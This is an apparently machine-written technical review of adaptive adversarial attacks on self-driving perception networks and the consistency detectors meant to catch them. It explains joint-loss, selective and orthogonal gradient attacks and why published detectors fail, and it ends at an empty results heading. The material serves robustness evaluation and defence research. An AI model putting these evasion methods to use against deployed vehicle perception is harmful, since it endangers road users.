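# Adaptive attacks that fool a perception network and its consistency detector together

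## Perception networks, consistency detectors and attackers who know about them

A self-driving car's perception system turns raw sensor data into a description of the road, with boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a label for every pixel, and an estimate of the distance to each surface. Neural networks do most of this work, and small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make their outputs badly wrong. One proposed safeguard is a consistency detector, an add-on check that compares outputs that should agree, such as depth and segmentation or the objects found in camera and lidar data, and raises an alarm when they do not. An attacker who knows about the check can look for one change to the input that makes the perception wrong but keeps the outputs in agreement. Researchers who build such checks tend to report that this is very hard, but researchers who specialise in breaking defences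 have beaten many add-on detectors for ordinary image classifiers and expect to beat these too.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, describes a chain of three stages. Perception interprets data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), planning predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Each stage relies on the one before it, so a perception error can end in sudden braking or a collision. Some perception systems merge the raw data of several sensors before extracting anything from it. Others process each sensor's data separately and then match the results, for instance by pairing a lidar bounding box with a camera bounding box when the two overlap enough.

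Running a separate network for each task takes a lot of computation, so a common design shares most of it. An encoder converts the camera image into features (grids of numbers summarising the image), and several heads each turn those features into the output for one task. Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a network of this kind with heads for distance, semantic segmentation (a class for every pixel), motion (moving or static, for every pixel) and object detection. They attacked one head at a time on 100 test images and measured the effect on all four. When they attacked segmentation, with full access to the network and without aiming for a particular wrong output, segmentation quality fell by 86.8%, object detection by 37.6% and motion by only 5.0%. Attacking object detection instead lowered it by 39.8%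 and segmentation by 5.1%. Sobh and colleagues attribute the small effect on motion mainly to the fact that the motion head compares two frames and the attack changed only one.

An attack on one task therefore also damages the others through the shared features, but unevenly, and a consistency detector depends on that unevenness. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect using a separate network for each task. Their consistency score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the share of objects on which an object detector and an instance segmentation network (which outlines each object with its own mask) agree. For one pair of networks, the score was 0.91 on clean road images, 0.1 under a perturbation aimed at the object detector, and 0.06 under one aimed at the segmentation network.

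The perturbation aimed at the object detector also cut the segmentation network's mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy measure for both tasks) from 19.8 to 7.1. But the two networks made different errors, so their outputs disagreed on the number, sizes and labels of objects. Chen and colleagues found that their check worked best on pairs of similar networks, where a perturbation transfers most readily from one to the other. To get past the check, an attacker therefore has to make both outputs wrong in the same way.

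*Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) illustrates the hope behind the approach with a car whose network both classifies objects and estimates depth. If an attacker corrupts one output, the car can still rely on the other, as long as the attacker targets only one.

### Budgets and gradient attacks

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean input x to produce x′ = x + δ. An attacker with no limit on δ could replace the whole picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of the change. Under the l∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so each colour value of each pixel may change by at most ε. Under the l2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

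The l2 and l∞ norms allow very different changes to an image. A colour image of 192 by 640 pixels has 368,640 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level scale, is hard to notice and has an l2 length of about 19. Turning 120 black pixels white has about the same l2 length but far exceeds an l∞ budget of 8/255. Some papers define the budget ε in other ways. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022), whose consistency detector compares edges in the image, the depth map and the segmentation, defines ε as the root-mean-square change per value. This equals the l∞ size when every value shifts by the same amount, but for random noise the l∞ size is larger. Values of ε from two papers are comparable only if the norm and the scale match.

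Real attackers don't have to respect such a budget. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels by a lot. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-bounded setting is "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a system that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. However, a system that is robust within the budget may still fail on the road.

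To find a damaging δ, the attacker uses a loss function and its gradient, as training does. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network's output for the input x is far from the correct answer y. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The choice of L depends on the head. Sobh and colleagues used squared error for distance and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for segmentation.

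Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step and spends the whole l∞ budget on it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why such a small step has such a large effect. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and sums the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each one stays the same size. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

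The gradient at the clean image becomes a poor guide once the image has moved, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, which is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an l∞ budget, the projection clips each value to the range from x − ε to x + ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one specific wrong output, so they replace y with that output and step down the loss instead of up. Chen and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps with ε = 16/255.

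Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence was that when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. However, their experiments used classifiers of small images and a single loss. An attacker who must also keep a consistency score high has to meet two goals with one perturbation, and the clustering result does not show that PGD would work equally well for that.

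### Thresholds, false alarms, ROC and AUC

A consistency detector gives each input a consistency score and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. A network's outputs are occasionally inconsistent even on clean images, so every threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks. In Chen and colleagues' score distributions, a threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images and one of 0.2 would miss attacked images.

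A consistency detector trades off its false alarm rate, the share of clean inputs it flags, against its detection rate, the share of attacked inputs it flags. Klingner and colleagues set their thresholds using only clean validation images, by choosing the fraction of these images that may fall below the threshold. This is good practice because the defender does not have to guess what the attacks will look like. Papers commonly report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

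A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. Klingner and colleagues' curves show how much the choice of threshold matters. Against FGSM with ε = 4 on the KITTI street scenes, their consistency detector caught about 90% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 20%, but 42% at a false alarm rate of 5%. With ε = 16, it separated clean and attacked images perfectly.

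The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a check's performance across all thresholds in one number. *RAID* (2020), on detecting attacks against classifiers, explains AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means the check does no better than chance. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) reports values near 0.5 for weak image disturbances, but missing these did not matter because they did not harm the object detector.

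AUC overstates how useful a consistency detector would be in a car, because it includes performance at thresholds that no car could use. In the extreme case, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 could catch no attacks at any false alarm rate under 5%. Klingner and colleagues ran their network at 20 frames per second, and at that speed a 5% rate means an average of one false alarm every second. A deployed detector would need a much stricter threshold or a way to combine results across frames, and a stricter threshold makes attacks easier to hide.

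### What the attacker knows

The same consistency detector can look excellent or useless depending on what its evaluators assume about the attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three cases that apply directly to consistency detectors.

- The unaware attacker (their term is "zero-knowledge") attacks the perception network and has no idea that a check is in place.
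- The white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights of everything, including the check and its parameters, and tries to evade both together.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows that a check of a certain type exists and how the defender trained it, but lacks its parameters and the exact training data. Such an attacker typically trains a substitute, attacks that, and hopes that the perturbation transfers.

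Carlini and Wagner point out that if an attacker unaware of the detector gets through, the other tests are unnecessary. They also note that if a white-box attacker fails, a limited-knowledge attacker will fail too, since that task is strictly harder. The second inference assumes a competent white-box attack, and much of the dispute over consistency detectors is about whether that assumption holds.

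Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call resistance to the unaware attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no evidence of resistance to later attacks. They ask for an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs after the defence is fixed, knowing how it works and seriously trying to find out why existing attacks fail against it. Running a standard attack with its default settings does not qualify. They argue partly from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows its design. A defender may keep some information secret, such as a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system.

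For consistency detectors, limited-knowledge attacks are often close to white-box attacks. Klingner and colleagues' check, for instance, has no trained weights. It extracts edges by a fixed rule and compares them using a published similarity measure. An attacker who has the perception network and the paper lacks only the thresholds, and can work around this by aiming for scores typical of clean images.

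In this literature, a "white-box" attacker does not necessarily take the consistency check into account. Chen and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has the weights of the network under attack, but in their main experiments the perturbation targets only one of the two networks and is computed without using the consistency score. The AUC of 99.9% that they report for their best pairs therefore measures resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the check. They test an informed attacker separately.

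### Success means wrong and unflagged

An attack on a system with a consistency detector succeeds on an input when the perception network's output is wrong and the detector raises no alarm. The joint success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) use a version for classifiers called SR@N, the share of inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label and escape detection when the false alarm rate is N%. They note that an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of inputs get the wrong label and the detector flags none, or that all inputs get the wrong label and the detector flags 6%.

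The two separate averages do not determine the joint success rate. Suppose the perception network is wrong on 95 of 100 attacked images and the consistency detector flags 60, leaving 40 unflagged. If the network is wrong on all 40, the joint success rate is 40%. If the 5 images it gets right are all among the 40, the rate is 35%. The same averages are consistent with any rate from 35% to 40%.

That interval is narrow because the perception network fails on almost every image. If it were wrong on 60 images and the detector raised alarms on 60, the joint rate could be anywhere from zero, if the alarms fell on exactly the images that went wrong, to 40%. In general, if a share w of the attacked inputs is wrong and the consistency detector flags a share f, the joint rate lies between w − f (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of w and 1 − f. Multiplying w by 1 − f gives a point inside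 the interval, 38% in the 95-and-60 case, but this assumes that alarms and errors are unrelated, and a consistency detector is supposed to make them related.

Accuracy measures for driving perception, such as mAP, pool the detections from a whole dataset, so evaluators cannot tell from a drop in mAP from 30 to 1 on how many images the car would have missed a pedestrian. To report a joint success rate, they must first decide what counts as a wrong output for a single image, such as a missing vehicle or a depth error above some limit, and then check whether the detector raised an alarm on that same image.

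## The joint loss, and how add-on detectors fell to it

To beat a consistency detector, an attacker must simultaneously fool the perception network, keep the perturbation within the budget, and avoid triggering the detector. People attacking image classifiers faced this problem first, because researchers had proposed at least ten add-on detectors for classifiers by 2017. The method that broke those detectors is still the starting point for attacks on consistency detectors.

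### From three conditions to one loss

Let g(x′) measure how suspicious the detector finds x′, on a scale where it raises an alarm when g(x′) is above zero. For a consistency score s with threshold τ, g(x′) = τ − s(x′). An attacker who wants a particular wrong output t from the perception network f needs an x′ with

f(x′) = t, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and g(x′) ≤ 0

PGD already handles the first two conditions. It lowers a loss L(f, x′, t) that stands in for f(x′) = t, and it projects the image back inside the budget, which is easy because the budget is a simple shape.

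The third condition is harder. The images that pass the detector form an irregular region whose boundary depends on the weights of the networks, and no simple operation moves an image to the nearest point inside it. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the usual way round this, a Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces a hard limit with a price for exceeding it. The attacker minimises

L(f, x′, t) + λ · g(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

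This is the joint loss. An attacker who accepts any wrong output instead maximises L(f, x′, y) − λ · g(x′), where y is the correct output.

The number λ sets how much perception error the attacker will give up for a lower suspicion score. Suppose raising one pixel value increases L at a rate of 0.3 and lowers g at a rate of 0.1. With λ = 1, the joint loss rises at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the attacker lowers the pixel, which increases both the perception error and the suspicion score. With λ = 5, the rate is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the attacker raises the pixel, which reduces both. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the pixel moves by the full step size in either case.

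At λ = 0 the attacker ignores the detector. If λ is very large, the result tends to be an image that raises no alarm but that the network reads correctly. A good value lies in between and depends on the scales of L and g, so λ values aren't comparable across detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't know the workable range in advance, and that a value that suits the end of the search may not suit the beginning. An evaluator should therefore try several values and count the attack on an image as successful if any of them works.

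### "Adversarial" as one more class

Carlini and Wagner found a way to avoid choosing λ when the detector is itself a neural network. Take a classifier with N classes, and let Z_F(x)_i be its logit for class i, the raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The detector gives a single number Z_D(x), which is positive when it judges the image adversarial. They combined the two into a classifier G with N + 1 classes:

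G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i for i ≤ N

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

The extra class stands for "adversarial". If the classifier's logits are 2, 7 and 4 and the detector gives 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 and wins. If the detector gives −0.5, the extra class scores 3.5 and the second class wins, as it would without a detector. So as long as the largest logit is positive, any image that G assigns to the target class t fools the classifier and passes the detector.

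The attacker can now treat G as an ordinary classifier and attack it in the ordinary way. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} G(x′)_i − G(x′)_t, −κ )

Here c balances the size of the perturbation against success, and κ sets how far the target class must lead. The loss ℓ compares the target class with its strongest current rival. If that rival is another label, the attack works on the classifier. If the classifier already outputs t but the detector flags the input, the difference between the rival and the target reduces to Z_D · Z_t, and the attack works mainly on the detector.

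They chose this formula for G because it is mostly linear. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of c would work throughout.

The construction doesn't carry over directly to driving perception, where a network outputs many boxes or a depth for every pixel and has no single list of class scores to extend. Most attacks on consistency detectors therefore use the weighted sum L + λ · g instead.

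### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, three used principal component analysis (which re-expresses data along its main directions of variation), two used other statistical tests, and two randomised the classifier or blurred the image. They used images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They tested each detector against attackers with up to three levels of knowledge, from not knowing the detector existed to knowing it fully (white-box).

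Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, mainly because many designers had tested only against weak attacks such as FGSM. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from their own attack, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. The two detectors that learned directly from attacked images needed a 40% false alarm rate to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, although their designers had made no claims about that dataset. A statistical test that compares whole batches of images could not distinguish 100 attacked digits from clean ones, and it also failed on CIFAR-10 with a batch of 10,000.

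The informed attacker beat every detector. Because the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, the natural measure of a detector's value is how much larger it forces that perturbation to be. Carlini and Wagner's figures for three of the detectors were:

| Detector | Images | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker: mean l2 size without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 98% detection accuracy | 2.05 and 2.31 |
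| Network that reads the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| Dropout randomisation | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 and 3.68 |

The first two detectors made very little difference. Even with the 34% increase for the second, people still could not tell the attacked images from the originals.

Dropout randomisation was the strongest of the ten detectors. It runs the classifier about 30 times with random units switched off and flags the input if the predictions vary. On CIFAR-10, attackers needed a perturbation about five times larger to evade it, but people still could not see the change.

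Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on this detector used the usual combined classifier G, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They traced the failure to their own loss, which computed the detector's score from probabilities instead of logits, and no value of c worked. They then dropped G and searched for an image that several fixed random copies of the network all put in the target class, which succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector survives an informed attack.

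Their attack on a detector based on kernel density, which measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images of the same class, used a separate penalty:

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 )

KDE(x′) is the density score, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty drops to zero once the attacked image looks at least as typical as half of the training images, so the attacker doesn't push the score further and doesn't need to know the detector's threshold. The attack first found a misclassified image and then altered it until the penalty disappeared, which allowed a different constant in each phase. On MNIST the mean perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 the detector had already failed against an attacker unaware of it, because 80% of attacked images scored as more typical than the originals.

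### Why the hallmarks of attacks were not intrinsic

Each of these detectors tested for a property that seemed common to attacked images and absent from natural ones, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" separating the two.

Carlini and Wagner's clearest example is a detector based on principal components. Attacked MNIST digits put far more weight on the last components than natural digits do. These components are concentrated on pixels at the border of the image, which are nearly always exactly zero because MNIST centers each digit in a blank frame. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly because nothing prevents it, and the detector relies on those changes. An attacker who restricts the perturbation to the first components evades the detector. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between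 natural and attacked images.

Disagreement between a perception system's outputs might be a hallmark of the same kind, since the loss for an attack on one output has no term that makes the others match. The argument for consistency detectors is that making the outputs wrong in the same way is much harder than leaving some border pixels alone. This is plausible, but the 2017 study did not test it, since none of the ten detectors compared separate tasks or sensors.

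### The next generation of detectors

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four newer detectors that had been published at major security or machine learning venues and not yet broken. Where the gradients for fooling the network and evading the detector conflict, their attack adjusts each step so that progress on one goal does not undo progress on the other. With ε = 8/255 under the l∞ norm and a 5% false alarm rate, it reached a 100% joint success rate against all four.

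One of the four detectors is close in design to a consistency detector. It feeds the image to the original classifier and a transformed version to a second classifier, and it raises an alarm when their predictions differ in a suspicious way. At the smaller perturbation budget of 0.01, its designers' results implied an attack success rate of at most 9%, but Bryniarski and colleagues reached 93%. However, both classifiers do the same task on the same image, so comparing their outputs is a weaker test of agreement than comparing depth with segmentation.

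### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Breaking detectors one at a time doesn't show that the next one will fail, but Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gave a general reason to doubt new detectors. The year before, he and three colleagues had broken thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each.

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as a single function f_det that returns either a label or a rejection. This function is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such function, he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

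1. Run f_det on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that f_det accepts, and output the label that f_det gives to that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and f_det accepts x. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. At that distance f_det either rejects an image or labels it correctly, and it accepted this one, so the label is correct. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

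The new classifier is impractical because step 2 requires a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently for a neural network. Tramèr argues that it still matters because computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. The standard method, adversarial training, trains a classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it can reach perfect robust accuracy on the training images but much lower accuracy on new ones, which suggests that the limit is data. The construction needs no extra data, so a claim to have built a robust detector at distance ε should be about as surprising as a claim to have built a robust classifier at ε/2.

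Conversely, a robust classifier at ε/2 yields an inefficient robust detector at ε, but the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack. Detection may therefore allow a perturbation budget up to twice as large, which is a useful gain.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he took the robust accuracy to be at least 1 minus the sum of the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's error rate on clean images. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56% under the l2 norm with ε = 4. The best robust classifier he knew of reached 10% at ε = 2. In 12 of the 14 cases the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested their detectors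 only against fixed attacks.

This comparison is a plausibility check and cannot show that any particular detector fails. It also requires up-to-date figures on how well robust classifiers perform.

### Applying the argument to several outputs or sensors

Tramèr proves the theorem for classifiers, but the proof requires only a rule for deciding whether an output is acceptable for the clean scene. Once evaluators fix such a rule, such as no missing vehicle and no depth error above some limit, the proof also covers a perception network with a consistency detector, however the detector chooses what to compare. If disagreement between depth and segmentation exposed every harmful perturbation up to ε, a car could in principle repair an image attacked at ε/2 by searching nearby for an image on which the two outputs agree.

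The argument applies in full to several tasks that share one camera image, because one perturbation reaches every output. When a detector compares several sensors, the theorem gives a reason for suspicion only if the attacker can alter all of them. If the attacker changes only the camera image, a robust camera–lidar system implies a robust way of combining an attacked image with clean lidar data, which is unsurprising because a system could achieve that by ignoring the camera.

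The plausibility check also gives less reason to doubt a strong claim about a consistency detector for driving. Tramèr could compare detectors with years of results on robust classifiers for the same datasets, but driving networks have no comparable record. A perception network with several heads also trains on depth and mask labels that a plain classifier doesn't use, and those labels may make robust perception easier.

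The theorem does not cover stickers. It relies on the triangle inequality, which requires that two changes combined measure no more than the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for a sticker, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, violates this, because two small stickers in different corners of an image do not fit within one sticker of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for stickers.

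### Add-on detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on add-on detectors often include a joint attack in their own evaluations, which few did in 2017, but the quality of these tests varies. *USAD* (2026) tests its statistical detector by maximising the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, which is the joint loss with λ fixed at 1. Testing a single value is weak evidence of robustness, because the right λ depends heavily on the scales of the two terms.

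Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested three values. Their detector checks whether a classifier's inner layers fit together, partly by trying to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one, and whether the output stays stable when the image changes slightly. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 99.99% for AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Under a joint attack at ε = 8/255, with a 5% false alarm rate, 77% to 79% of the images the classifier had originally got right were misclassified without an alarm.

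The largest value they tried, λ = 1, gave the strongest attack at every false alarm rate they report. At a 25% false alarm rate, the joint success rate was about 56% with λ = 1 and 46% with λ = 0.25. The best value may therefore be above 1, and the true success rates may be higher than those reported. Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks on their detector have yet to be tried.

Their detector looked far better on top of an adversarially trained classifier, where the joint attack failed on about 93% of images. Tramèr's arithmetic provides a rough check on this result. The 93% counts only images that the classifier labels correctly when clean, and it ignores false alarms. If the classifier were right on 85% of clean images, the robust accuracy would be at least 0.85 × 93% − 5%, or about 74%, where the 5% accounts for false alarms. If it were right on 95%, the figure would be about 84%.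 Tramèr put the best robust classifier at half the budget at about 79% in 2021, for training without extra data. The claim is therefore near the edge of what was plausible then, and an independent attack would test it better than this calculation does.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, had earlier made an even stronger claim for a combined defence. Their detector attacks each incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label, on the theory that attacked images sit close to a decision boundary and so need fewer steps. They report that combining it with adversarial training and a second detector cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%. But attacked images sit near the boundary largely because attackers usually stop as soon as the label changes, and an attacker can choose to go further, for example by raising κ in Carlini and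 Wagner's loss. Zhao and colleagues answer that going further may need a perturbation that people can see. A 0% success rate is suspicious in this field, and this figure comes from the detector's designers.

In the most informative recent test, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked four common detectors through the detectors' own scores, using ε = 8/255 on three image datasets. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, the detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial images. AUC values were mostly below 10%, and all were well below the 50% of random guessing, so the detectors generally rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

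Their own detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which raises an alarm when it gives too little probability to the class that the first classifier chose. To pass this agreement check, an attacker has to fool both networks in the same direction. They trained the verifier on images from a joint attack on both networks. It let through 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 51% on STL-10, another set of photographs. Without training against attacks, it let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10. Comparing two networks therefore gave almost no protection by itself, and the gain came from making the second network hard to fool, as Tramèr's theorem would lead one to expect.

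The protection was also narrow, and the verifier had trained only on l∞ attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far switched to an l2 attack with a budget of 3.0, 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier, but only 38% did on STL-10. The verifier was also less accurate than the first classifier on clean images (86% against 93% on CIFAR-10).

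## When the two goals pull in opposite directions

The joint loss uses a single number, λ, to divide one perturbation budget between making the perception wrong and keeping the detector from flagging the input. If λ is badly chosen, the attack fails, and an evaluator may wrongly conclude that the detector is robust. Bryniarski and colleagues call the underlying problem perturbation waste, which occurs when an attack satisfies one condition by a wide margin and misses the other. If the conditions are c₁(x′) ≤ 0 and c₂(x′) ≤ 0, waste means that c₁(x′) < −m for some margin m > 0 while c₂(x′) > 0.

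Suppose a consistency detector raises an alarm when its score falls below 0.5. If an attacked image scores 0.9 but the network still finds every vehicle in it, the attacker used too much of the perturbation budget on the detector and could have accepted a lower score in exchange for more perception error. If an image hides a truck completely but scores 0.45, it fools the network but triggers the alarm. In both cases, dividing the same budget differently might have fooled both the network and the detector.

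### Why one λ may not last the whole search

Suppose an attacker accepts any wrong output and wants to raise the perception error L while lowering the detector's suspicion g. Let a be the gradient of L and b the gradient of −g. A small step d changes L by about a · d and −g by about b · d. The gradient of the joint loss gives the step d = a + λb.

Suppose the input has only two values, with a = (4, 0) and b = (−1, 1). The goals conflict, because raising the first value increases the perception error but also makes the detector more suspicious. The step a + λb has these effects:

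change in L: a · (a + λb) = 16 − 4λ

change in −g: b · (a + λb) = −4 + 2λ

The step raises the perception error only if λ is below 4 and lowers the suspicion only if λ is above 2, so it does both only for λ between 2 and 4. With λ = 1 the step is (3, 1), which raises the error by 12 but also raises the suspicion by 2. With λ = 5 it is (−1, 5), which lowers the suspicion by 6 but also lowers the error by 4.

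The same calculation works for any two gradients that conflict. If c is the size of the cosine of the angle between them, λ must satisfy

c · ‖a‖/‖b‖ < λ < (1/c) · ‖a‖/‖b‖

The relative lengths of the gradients determine where the workable range lies, and the angle between them determines how wide it is. The range's position and width change as the attack alters the image.

The lengths change partly because of the usual loss functions. The gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero while a network is confident in the correct answer and grows as the network starts to make mistakes. Suppose a grows from (0.4, 0) at the start of the search to (4, 0), while b stays the same. The workable range then moves from 0.2–0.4 to 2–4, and no single λ lies in both. If the attacker fixes λ at 3, the first step is (−2.6, 3), which lowers the perception error, and the search may end with an image that the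 detector accepts and the network reads correctly. With λ fixed at 0.3, the search advances both goals at first, but later every step makes the image more suspicious to the detector.

Yun and colleagues compared the gradient for misclassification with the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score of the layer-comparing detector described earlier. They used 1,000 correctly classified clean images and 1,000 successful PGD images with ε = 8/255. The median cosine was −0.03 on the clean images and −0.76 on the attacked ones, where the two gradients conflicted in 99.8% of cases. By the formula above, the largest workable λ is about a thousand times the smallest at a cosine of −0.03, but only 1.7 times the smallest at −0.76. So almost any λ works at the start of an attack, but the choice is narrow near the end. However, the PGD attack ignored the detector, and a joint attack may pass through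 images where the conflict is milder.

These ranges assume that the attacker steps along the gradient itself, but the usual l∞ version of PGD keeps only the sign of each component. With sign steps, no λ improves both goals in the two-value example. Every λ between 0 and 4 gives the same step, (1, 1), which raises the perception error but leaves the detector's score unchanged.

### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

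Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two attacks that do without λ. Selective gradient descent works on one goal at a time:

1. Run the perception network on the current image xₜ.
2. If the output is still correct, set d = a. If it is wrong, set d = b.
3. Move to xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · d) and repeat.

In a targeted attack, step 2 tests whether the network gives the attacker's chosen output. The attack never uses any of its budget on the detector while the network is still right. Because the two gradients are never added, a large one can't overwhelm a small one.

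Its weakness is that a step towards one goal can undo progress on the other. In the example, a step along a raises L by 16 but also raises suspicion by 4. A step along b then lowers suspicion by 2 but also lowers L by 4. When the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the search can go back and forth without making progress.

Orthogonal gradient descent changes only step 2. It removes from each gradient the part that would affect the other goal:

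if the output is still correct: d = a − [(a · b)/(b · b)] b

if the output is wrong: d = b − [(a · b)/(a · a)] a

In the example, a · b = −4 and b · b = 2. While the output is correct, the step is (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2). To first order (ignoring an error that shrinks quickly as the step gets smaller), this raises L by 8 and leaves the detector's score unchanged, since b · (2, 2) = 0. Once the output is wrong, the step is (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1), which lowers suspicion and, again to first order, leaves L unchanged.

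The joint loss could have produced both steps. The step (2, 2) equals a + 2b, and (0, 1) points the same way as a + 4b, so they correspond to the two ends of the workable range of λ. When the goals conflict, orthogonal gradient descent is therefore equivalent to minimizing the joint loss with a λ that the attacker recalculates at every step.

The projection is easy to get wrong from the paper, whose formula for the first case, in the symbols used here, is a − proj_a b. In standard notation, proj_a b is the part of b that lies along a, which is (−1, 0) in the example. Subtracting it gives (5, 0), a longer step along a that makes the image more suspicious by 5. Bryniarski and colleagues state that the result should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so the formula they need is a − proj_b a, as above. An evaluator who codes the printed version gets selective gradient descent with odd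 step lengths, and can catch the mistake by checking whether b · d is zero.

Even a correct projection holds only approximately in practice. If the second value in the example has already reached the edge of the budget, clipping turns (2, 2) into (2, 0), which makes the image more suspicious to the detector. Taking signs can also break orthogonality, since (3, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 3) but its sign vector, (1, −1), is not.

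Orthogonal gradient descent also discards useful progress when the goals agree. If b were (1, 1), a plain step along a = (4, 0) would lower suspicion by 4 without setting back the other goal, but the formula removes the part of a that lies along b and leaves (2, −2). On Yun and colleagues' clean images, the misclassification and reconstruction gradients agreed in nearly half of cases. An evaluator can avoid this loss by subtracting only when a · b is negative.

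### Results on four published detectors

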